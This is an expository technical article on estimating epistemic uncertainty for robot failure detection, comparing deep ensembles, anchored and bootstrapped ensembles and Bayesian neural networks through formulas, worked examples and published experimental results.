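# Epistemic uncertainty from ensembles and Bayesian neural networks for robot failure detection, and its cost on embedded hardware

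## Silent failures in robot networks and what epistemic uncertainty measures

Many robots use neural networks to interpret camera images and choose movements. These networks return an output for every input, and a wrong output can look just like a right one. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned. Roboticists estimate it so that a robot can detect unreliable predictions while it is running. They usually run several plausible versions of the network on the same input and measure how far the predictions differ.

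Depth estimation networks can fail without any visible sign. Depth Anything V2 predicts the distance to the surface at every pixel of a single ordinary camera image, which lets a small robot do without a heavy laser scanner. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, ran it on ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes with known depth. Averaged over 100 video sequences, 76% of pixels came out within 25% of the true depth, but on some images that share dropped to zero. Every distance in such an image is off by at least 25%, so a wall four metres away would appear nearer than three metres or farther than five. The network still returns a complete depth map, and the map can look plausible. If it made every distance 30% too long, it would score zero on this measure but still look like a sensible picture of the room.

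The researchers could see these failures because ScanNet supplies the right answers. A robot in someone's kitchen has no such reference.

Networks that choose actions have the same weakness. Such a network, called a policy, learns to map a robot's observations to its actions, for instance a camera image to a target speed and direction. An ordinary forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, doesn't check whether the input resembles the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) describes how today's large multi-task policies tend to carry out erratic movements confidently in unfamiliar scenes, when they should abstain or ask for help.

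### Why detectors look for unfamiliar inputs

Failure detection means deciding, during a run, whether the robot is failing at its task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that, at each time step, takes the observations and actions so far and returns 1 for failure or 0 otherwise.

Some failure detectors are classifiers trained on examples of failure, but those examples are hard to collect. Xu and colleagues show one policy failing in six different ways at the simple job of putting a square on a peg: the square slips out early or late, lands at one of several wrong tilts, or never leaves the table. They also cite an earlier system that needed about 2,000 extra robot trajectories to learn its failure types. A classifier trained on one set of failures may also miss kinds that were not in that set.

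In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying human demonstrations, which are normally all successes. A run that is going wrong will therefore tend to produce observations unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and a detector can treat these as a sign of failure. This sign is imperfect, since a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) gives examples of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for a walking robot whose policy learned from 30 hours of human-driven routes. A blacked-out camera image is OOD. A blocked path is also OOD, because the drivers followed clear ones. So is a person who suddenly appears right in front of the robot, because skilled drivers steer around people early and the data therefore contain almost no close encounters.

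*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the field has no agreed, precise definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The paper separates two ideas that the term often blurs. One is a change in the conditions that produce the data, such as flying a delivery drone at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The other is the limit of what a particular model has learned. A model can be incompetent on a rare input even when conditions have not changed, because the training set held too few examples like it. Epistemic uncertainty concerns this limit, so in principle it can also flag unfamiliar inputs that appear under unchanged conditions.

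### Missing knowledge and noisy data

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction with two questions. Will a fair coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both, but only the second can be settled by study, in this case by checking a dictionary.

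Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more relevant data would reduce it. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the data itself, so collecting more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

Data of a different kind can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Adding a sensor to a robot can have the same effect. Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what the robot can measure and what sort of model it uses.

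### Splitting the total

To put numbers on this, let *x* be the input, *y* the quantity to predict, *w* the network's weights and *D* the training data. Many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. The posterior, p(*w* | *D*), is the probability distribution over weights given the training data. A Bayesian prediction averages over it:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

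Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so engineers represent the posterior with *M* models. They either train several networks separately or sample weights from an approximate posterior.

Averaging the models' predictions gives a reasonable prediction but discards their disagreement, which a monitor needs. The average probability of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is known. The monitor therefore has to measure the disagreement between the individual predictions before averaging them.

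Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two ways to do so. For regression, where the output is a number such as a distance, they use the law of total variance:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x,w]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

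The aleatoric term is the average of the noise variances the models predict. The epistemic term is the variance of their mean predictions. Suppose two depth networks predict 2 metres and 4 metres for the same pixel, each with a noise variance of 0.01 square metres. The average prediction is 3 metres, the epistemic variance is 1 square metre and the aleatoric variance is 0.01. If both had predicted 3 metres with a noise variance of 1.01, the total variance would be the same, but the epistemic part would be zero.

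Variance can miss disagreements between policies. If an obstacle is dead ahead, one policy might steer straight on while another swerves left or right with equal probability. Both have an average steering angle of zero, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the policies disagree. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes this general point to argue for a measure that accounts for the whole shape of each predicted distribution.

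That measure is the second decomposition, the standard one for classification. It uses entropy, H(*p*) = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats.

$$\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{total: entropy of the average}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p(y\mid x,w)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric: average entropy}}$$

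The left-hand side is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about which weights are right by seeing the true outcome. If all the models make the same prediction, it is zero, because the outcome cannot favour one model over another.

Take a robot whose models each predict the probability of a collision on the current path.

| Collision probabilities from the models | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
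|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.01, half 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

The average and the total are the same in every row. In the top row every model gives the two outcomes equal probability, as it might for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb half the time. In the middle row every model is nearly certain, but half of them must be badly wrong, and the training data was not enough to determine which half.

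A robot facing a 50% chance of collision should brake in either case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of a system's uncertainty may not matter when it has to decide immediately. The source matters when the system can postpone the decision, hand it to a person, or choose what data to collect next. More data would help with the middle row but not the top one.

Depeweg and colleagues found that the epistemic term tracks missing data, at least on small problems. They sampled 750 points from a curve whose noise varied along its length, with most of the points in three clusters. The epistemic estimate rose where points were scarce, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. When they used each measure to choose new points to label, the epistemic one produced the better model on this problem and on a simulated two-dimensional system with more complex noise. On a third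 problem the two measures did about equally well because they happened to rise and fall together.

### What a single softmax output leaves out

A classification network normally ends in a softmax, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. The top probability can be a misleading measure of the network's confidence, although stopping the robot when it is low seems reasonable.

This falls short partly because, with a single model, the entropy of the average equals the average entropy, so the epistemic term in the formula is zero for every input. An output of 0.5 could belong to any row of the table.

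The other reason, which is worse for failure detection, is that training constrains the softmax output only where there are data. Elsewhere the output can be anything. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on the same one-dimensional data, which had some ambiguous regions and a gap in the middle. All five gave high entropy in the ambiguous regions, but in the gap some gave high entropy and some low. The mutual information across the five was high only in the gap. If a robot had just one of those networks, chance would determine whether it got high entropy in the gap.

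Softmax confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether they could recognise pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured the chance that a random house-number picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 picture. Softmax entropy from a single network reached 94.4%, against 97.2% for the mutual information of five networks, a small gap for five times the computation. They suggest the gap is small because standard test sets contain few ambiguous images, so the two kinds of uncertainty rarely get confused. A robot's camera probably produces many more ambiguous images, because of blur and glare.

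### Where the split misleads

Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error that they all share. Sudhakar and colleagues trained ten depth networks on indoor images and tested them on forests, cities and roads. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, yet the ensemble's uncertainty stayed comparatively low. If the networks' predictions are within about a metre of each other but tens of metres from the true distance, their spread is much smaller than the error.

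The score also has an upper limit. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show in *Position* that *M* equally weighted models can add at most ln *M* nats of epistemic uncertainty, or about 1.61 nats for five models. A slightly unusual input and an extremely unusual one can therefore get similar scores.

Mutual information can also be low when nothing is known about the risk. The bottom row of the table represents this case in the usual way, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it scores 0.193 nats, less than a third of the middle row. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several formal objections, and cites work in which existing estimators did little better than chance once the data contained substantial noise. If that finding carries over to robots, it is a serious problem, because noisy data are where a separate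 epistemic score is supposed to justify its extra computation.

Aldomà and colleagues used five networks and the same pairing of CIFAR-10 with house numbers, but found that the foreign images did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the familiar ones. Epistemic uncertainty was also the weakest of the scores they tried for deciding which images to reject. These results are hard to reconcile with the 97.2% that Mukhoti and colleagues measured. The difference may come partly from the networks and partly from the comparison, since Aldomà and colleagues first matched images by total entropy. The decomposition is algebraically exact, but the epistemic uncertainty computed from a handful of networks is most safely treated as a rough estimate that needs to be checked on each task.

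### The monitoring loop

A robot uses that estimate inside a loop that runs alongside the policy:

1. The robot takes in an input, usually a camera image together with its own joint positions or speed.
2. Several models, or several random draws of the weights, each make a prediction from it.
3. A formula such as the epistemic variance or the mutual information turns their disagreement into a single score.
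4. The monitor compares the score with a threshold, which can change over the course of a task.
5. If the score is above the threshold, a fallback takes over from the policy.

Many systems just stop after an alarm. Wang and colleagues' robot instead backs up along its recent path or turns away from the part of the image that triggered the alarm, and it calls for a person only after several failed attempts. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this kind of run-time monitoring scales to policies that are too complex to verify in advance but gives weaker guarantees.

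An alarm's usefulness depends on when it comes. Sinha and colleagues ask for monitors that warn before a failure happens. Some existing monitors, including Sentinel in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), aim only to detect failures as they occur. That may be enough when a robot drops a towel, but not when it could hit a pedestrian. The second step of the loop also takes time, because ten networks need ten forward passes for every image, and the robot may be moving while they run.

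## Deep ensembles and the disagreement between their members

A deep ensemble is a set of plausible networks, made by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights. An ensemble needs only small changes to an ordinary training script. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, though their lead narrows once the individual networks are calibrated, so that their confidence matches how often they are right.

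### The algorithm

For regression, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network two outputs for each input *x*: a mean μ(*x*), and a variance σ²(*x*) for the noise it expects around that mean.
2. Make *M* copies with different random initial weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Run all the copies on the new input and combine their means and variances.

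The loss in step 3 comes from the Gaussian distribution. For one training example with true value *y*, it is

$$\ell=\frac{\ln\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}$$

The second term penalises errors, most heavily where the network predicted a small variance. The first term penalises large variances, which keeps the network from shrinking the second term by predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. Over many noisy examples, the network therefore learns roughly how large its errors tend to be for each kind of input, without variance labels in the training data.

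Step 4 treats the ensemble as an equal mixture of *M* Gaussians, whose mean and variance are

$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_{m}\mu_m,\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The first sum in the variance is the aleatoric part from the law of total variance, and the second is the epistemic part. For classification, the ensemble averages the members' softmax probabilities.

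The original method also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in the direction that increases the loss. This helped on some datasets, but on one of the image tasks the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added members, as it should for unfamiliar images. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

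### Why members agree near the data

A straight line shows the mechanism and can be solved by hand. Suppose the model is *y* = *a* + *bx* and the only training example is *y* = 2 at *x* = 1. Each member starts with *a* and *b* drawn at random with standard deviation α, and gradient descent then reduces the squared error. That error depends only on the sum *a* + *b*. Training therefore moves *a* and *b* by equal amounts until they sum to 2, and it leaves their difference where it started. Every trained line passes through the training point, but at its own slope. Across members, the standard deviation of the predictions is

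$$\text{spread}(x)=\frac{\alpha\,|x-1|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is zero at the training point, 1.4α at *x* = 3 and 2.8α at *x* = 5.

Neural networks are far more flexible than lines, but their training loss also penalises differences between members only where there are examples. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that networks trained from different random starts learn very different functions. Networks taken from a single training run made similar predictions, even when their weights had changed a lot. An ensemble therefore gains more from training each member from a different random start than from saving several snapshots of one run.

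In *DADEE*, Ataei and Dhiman (2024) ran a similar test with small neural networks. They sampled 513 noisy points from the curve *y* = *x*³/5 − *x*, leaving a gap between −0.75 and 0.75, and trained five networks that each predicted only a mean. Where there was data, the spread of model-based methods like this one shrank towards zero as the training set grew, even though the noise stayed the same. Disagreement cannot replace the predicted variance in step 1, because members that have learned the same curve will agree however noisy the measurements are.

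### Bootstrapped data and anchored weights

Bootstrapping trains each member on its own sample of the data, made by drawing *N* examples at random with replacement from the original *N*. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them more than once. If a prediction depends on a handful of examples, members trained without them will predict something different, so the spread reflects which data happened to be collected. However, each member also learns from fewer distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse, and that random initialization and shuffling gave enough variety. Robot researchers have still used bootstrapped ensembles in navigation.

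Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapping cannot produce uncertainty that is absent from the observed data. In the line example there is only one training point, so every resample is identical and all the disagreement still comes from the starting weights. To address this, they add to each member a second network with random weights that are never trained. Near the data, the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed network's output. Elsewhere it has no training signal to do so, and the fixed network's random output affects the member's prediction.

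Anchored ensembles, which Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, get a similar effect by changing the loss. Ordinary weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, pulls the weights of every member towards zero and so makes the members more alike. Anchoring pulls member *j* towards its own random set of weights instead:

$$\text{loss}_j=\frac1N\sum_{n}\big(y_n-\hat y_j(x_n)\big)^2+\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prior},i}}\big(w_{j,i}-w^{\text{anchor}}_{j,i}\big)^2$$

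The anchors are draws from the prior, the distribution of weights that the designer considers plausible before seeing any data. As the number of training examples *N* grows, the examples outweigh the pull toward the anchors. Weights that the examples do not affect stay near their anchors, so they still differ between members.

Pearce and colleagues trained networks on small pictures of clothing and counted how often the networks made predictions with at least 90% confidence for images from categories absent from the training data.

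| Networks | Held-out categories | Handwritten digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with weight decay | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| Five, no pull on the weights | 58% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Five, with weight decay | 43% | 7% | 14% |
| Five, anchored | 45% | 4% | 0.6% |

Anchoring helped most with the images least like the training data. With the held-out categories, which resemble the training data most closely, it did no better than weight decay, and the ensemble was still highly confident almost half the time. A slightly unusual cup or doorway that a robot encounters is probably more like these held-out categories than like random noise.

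Anchoring also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, on Ataei and Dhiman's curve. Outside the training data, the error fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Inside the training data, it fell only from 0.54 to 0.49 until they added a separate network to predict the size of the model's errors. They then simulated a wheeled robot that had to circle a couch while learning how its own controls worked. The robot broke a safety constraint on 24% of the relevant steps when its controller ignored uncertainty, and on 0.4% when the controller used an anchored ensemble and required a 90% probability of staying safe. They did not test a plain ensemble in that simulation, so the gain from anchoring itself is unknown.

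### How Bayesian an ensemble is

In the previous section, *M* models approximated the Bayesian average over the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) fits an ensemble into that formula by replacing the posterior with *M* equally weighted spikes, one at each trained solution. This replacement loses how probable each solution is under the true posterior and, because a spike has no width, the uncertainty around each solution.

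Another problem is that the size of the disagreement depends on the starting weights. In the line example, the ensemble matches the Bayesian posterior exactly if the starting weights follow the prior, but engineers choose starting weights to make training run smoothly. Doubling α doubles the spread, even though the training data are the same. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives the general form of this result for ensembles that fit their training data exactly. In experiments, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%.

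Anchoring ties the scale of the members' disagreement to a stated prior, which brings the ensemble closer to Bayesian inference but does not make it exact. For a single weight with a prior variance of 1 and data exactly as informative as the prior, the true posterior variance is 0.5, but Pearce and colleagues' analysis gives 0.25 for the anchored ensemble. The two variances match exactly for weights that the data do not constrain at all, and these weights should matter most on unfamiliar inputs. The analysis assumes Gaussian distributions over the weights, which is only roughly true of real networks.

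Later theory has linked the two approaches more closely. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive both from one optimisation problem over probability distributions. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) interprets an ensemble as Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. Such a prior can be as narrow as the members' agreement, so this interpretation gives no further reason to trust that agreement.

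### How ensemble size limits the score

A handful of members gives a noisy estimate of the spread. If the members' predictions for an input behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}$$

Under the same assumption, the last column below gives the chance that the measured spread is less than half its true value. An underestimate that large could keep a score under the alarm threshold.

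| Members | Relative error of the spread | Chance of measuring less than half the true spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 38% |
| 5 | 35% | 9% |
| 10 | 24% | 1.3% |

Ensembles of large robot policies often have only two members, because each member needs its own training and its own forward pass. Two members can easily agree on the same wrong answer by chance. Halving the sampling error in a five-member ensemble's variance estimate would take 17 members. The mutual information is also limited to ln *M* nats for an ensemble of *M* members, which is 0.69 for two members and 2.3 for ten.

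Accuracy levels off with far fewer networks than the disagreement score does. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. A team that chooses the ensemble size by accuracy may stop while the disagreement score is still noisy.

Even an infinite ensemble would only measure, very precisely, the spread that its training procedure produces. That spread can be far too small.

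### Agreeing on the wrong answer

With a second training example, *y* = 4 at *x* = 2, only one line passes through both points, so every member converges to *y* = 2*x* and they agree everywhere. If the true relation is a curve, their predictions at *x* = 100 are all wrong, but the spread is still zero. The members share an architecture and a training set, which together can determine their predictions even where there is no data.

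The main objection to ensembles as failure detectors is that their members can agree even when they are wrong. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions in practice. The depth networks that Sudhakar and colleagues tested outdoors had this problem. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an extreme case in networks that process graph-structured data, such as readings from linked road sensors. Members trained from different starting points made nearly the same predictions, and they kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. Under that shift, the ensemble improved on a single network's probability score by less than 3%. The paper presents this as a sharp departure from classic deep learning settings,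 so camera-based networks may do better.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) generalize the objection in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the data, the squared bias and the variance. If a model were trained many times, each time on newly collected data and from new starting weights, the bias would be the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and the variance would be the scatter around that average. Some of the scatter comes from the particular data collected and some from the randomness of training.

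A deep ensemble trains every member on the same dataset, so the spread of its predictions reflects only the randomness of training. It leaves out the scatter that different datasets would cause and the bias that the members share. The loss from step 3 pushes the predicted variance towards the squared error, so the bias is counted as noise in the data. For example, if a depth network is consistently 1 metre off in a region where the true noise variance is 0.01, it will learn a variance of about 1.01. The monitor then receives a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one, although the actual aleatoric uncertainty is low and the epistemic uncertainty is high.

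Jiménez and colleagues checked this on an artificial curve, where they could generate new datasets at will. They trained ten networks on each of 20 datasets and compared the variance across all 200 networks with each method's estimate.

| Training points | Variance across the reference networks | Deep ensemble | Bootstrapped ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

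The uncertainty estimates varied a lot between runs, but those from both kinds of ensemble were far too low. Bootstrapping did not recover the missing part, even though it is designed to vary the data. The deep ensemble's average bias was larger than the typical disagreement between its members, at 0.15 versus about 0.08 with 100 data points and 0.10 versus about 0.06 with 500. Bias and estimated uncertainty were largely uncorrelated across the methods tested.

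Much of the bias in neural networks comes from limited data and from the regularisation that limited data make necessary. This bias shrinks with more data, as it did here, so an epistemic score should include it. Arguably, not all bias is epistemic. If a model is too rigid to represent the truth, more data will not fix the resulting error, and the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty excludes it.

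They advise checking for bias separately on held-out data, combining several methods, and treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound. The ensemble results support the last point, but it doesn't hold for every method. In the same test, with 100 training points, two approximate Bayesian methods produced variances 50 to 100 times larger than the reference.

Aldomà and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of this kind would be insufficient. A network's prediction is conditional on its input. It gives the probability of each answer for this image and takes for granted that the image is a sensible one to ask about. They would also model how plausible the input itself is, given the training data:

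$$p(x,y\mid D)=p(x\mid D)\;p(y\mid x,D)$$

If all five members are wrongly confident in the same prediction when they extrapolate, the predictive distribution p(*y* | *x*, *D*) looks normal, but the input density p(*x* | *D*) should be tiny. The ensemble's epistemic score also rose steadily with its aleatoric score, so it did not isolate missing knowledge. In the image-rejection test, multiplying the softmax confidence by the true input density substantially improved the results.

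That density came from an oracle, which a robot doesn't have. Estimating the density of camera images is hard, and Aldomà and colleagues cite generative models that gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Their case that ensemble scores are missing something is stronger than their case that a density estimate can supply it. Single-pass methods, which need only one forward pass of the main network, often try to approximate the density with less computation by measuring how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features.

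### Whether a good ranking is enough

Defenders of ensembles can reply that a failure monitor only needs scores that are in the right order. If every score were five times too small, a threshold five times lower would raise the same alarms. Keller and colleagues make this point about decisions such as when to ask for help, but add that nothing guarantees the order will be right.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties on a published model that predicts the motion of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The model has five prediction heads on a shared network, and their disagreement is its epistemic score. Over 100-step forecasts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

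The predicted standard deviations were far too small. With a calibrated Gaussian, 68% of errors are smaller than one predicted standard deviation, but here only 4.6% were. This is partly because the published code feeds the average prediction back to all five heads after each step, so their separate errors never build up. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. Rescaling the original spread by a factor fitted on other recordings brought it to about the right level, but the predicted frequency of large errors was still wrong.

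A score like this could work with a threshold chosen from recorded data. It would be dangerous in a planner that keeps the robot two standard deviations away from a wall, because the planner would use the score directly as the standard deviation.

Singh's result covers one robot with one gait, on recordings that the model may have seen in training, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The outdoor depth images are a harder test of the ranking argument, because the networks were all wrong on them but still disagreed comparatively little. When failures score about the same as successes, the scores don't rank them correctly, and neither rescaling the scores nor moving the threshold will separate them.

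## Bayesian neural networks and sampling over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The spread of its predictions follows from the training data and a stated prior, whereas the spread of an ensemble also depends on incidental choices such as the scale of the initial weights. The common approximations to this distribution differ greatly in the computing resources they need, and each can give low uncertainty on inputs that the training data did not cover.

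### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights *w* after seeing the training data *D*:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The prior p(*w*) is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes small weights more plausible than large ones. The likelihood p(*D* | *w*) is the probability of the observed training outputs if *w* were the right weights, so it is high for weights that fit the data.

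Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for one setting of the weights takes one pass through the training set. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that ordinary training with weight decay already looks for the weights that maximize this product. That produces one network, but measuring disagreement between networks also requires the rest of the posterior.

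The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, the evidence p(*D*), integrates the product of the likelihood and the prior over every possible setting of the weights. Trying ten values per weight would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a network with 100 weights, and vision networks have millions. The integral also has no closed form, because the network's output depends on the weights through many nonlinear steps.

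Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the evidence. From the current weights, the algorithm proposes new ones and accepts them with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities. The evidence is the same for both densities, so it cancels. After a long enough run, the weights the algorithm visits are samples from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the usual version for neural networks, uses gradients to propose distant weights that still fit the data.

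These samplers are too slow for most robot networks. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) measured roughly a hundred times more arithmetic for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than for variational inference, the first approximation described below. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was impractical even for LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. It is mainly used as a reference on small problems.

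Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Klein trained small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and tested whether mutual information was higher far from the training data. The test used the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.97 for networks built from sine functions, 0.86 for the common ReLU function and 0.48 for the sigmoid, although the sigmoid networks were the most accurate, at 90%. Since the sampling was close to exact, the low score is probably due to the model. A sigmoid levels off for large inputs, so networks that agree near the data can also agree far from it.

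### Gaussian variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into ordinary optimisation by searching a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Blundell and colleagues gave every weight an independent Gaussian whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are both learned. This independence assumption is called mean-field.

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Writing *q*(*w*) for the Gaussian approximation, one can split the logarithm of the evidence into two parts:

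$$\ln p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound (ELBO)}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

Because the left-hand side does not depend on *q*, raising the ELBO brings *q* closer to the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the likelihood and the prior, which are both easy to evaluate.

The first term of the ELBO rewards weights that fit the data. The second penalises distance from the prior. If the prior for each weight has mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty per weight is

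$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

This term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which stops the distribution from shrinking to a single value. A weight that strongly affects the fit ends up with a small σ, while one that hardly affects it stays near σ = 1.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
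2. Set each weight to *w* = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights and calculate the loss, which is the negative ELBO.
4. Use backpropagation to find how the loss changes with μ and σ, and adjust both.

Step 2 keeps the randomness in ε, so the loss is a smooth function of μ and σ that standard gradient methods can minimize. The trained network stores two numbers per weight, where an ordinary network stores one. At test time, the robot draws *M* sets of weights, makes one forward pass with each, and computes the variance or mutual information of the predictions with the same formulas as for an ensemble. Klein treats 30 draws as close to the minimum for a meaningful estimate. A later section covers a closed-form method that replaces these draws with one pass.

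According to Klein, a network that starts training with large values of σ can settle on high uncertainty for every input and never recover. The usual remedies are to start from the weights of an ordinary trained network and to scale down the KL term. Scaling down the KL term makes the posterior narrower than the data justify, because multiplying it by 0.1 has the same optimum as leaving it unchanged and counting every training example ten times.

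Mean-field approximations have a further weakness because they treat the weights as independent. Keller and colleagues note that they can underestimate the variance between separated regions of data. For example, consider the model *y* = *a* + *bx*², with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. With 50 training examples at *x* = −1 and 50 at *x* = 1, the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*. The prediction at *x* = 0 is *a* alone, which can still vary widely as long as *b* makes up the difference. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this dependence between *a* and *b*.

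| Input | Variance under the exact posterior | Variance with independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = −1 or 1, where the data are | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| *x* = 0, in the gap | 0.50 | 0.010 |

In the exact posterior, *a* and *b* each vary widely but in opposite directions. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this correlation. If they were wide, most samples would fit the data poorly, so the optimisation makes both narrow. The variance in the gap is then fifty times too small, and lower than at the training points. A robot whose model was trained only on slow and fast driving could have this problem at medium speed.

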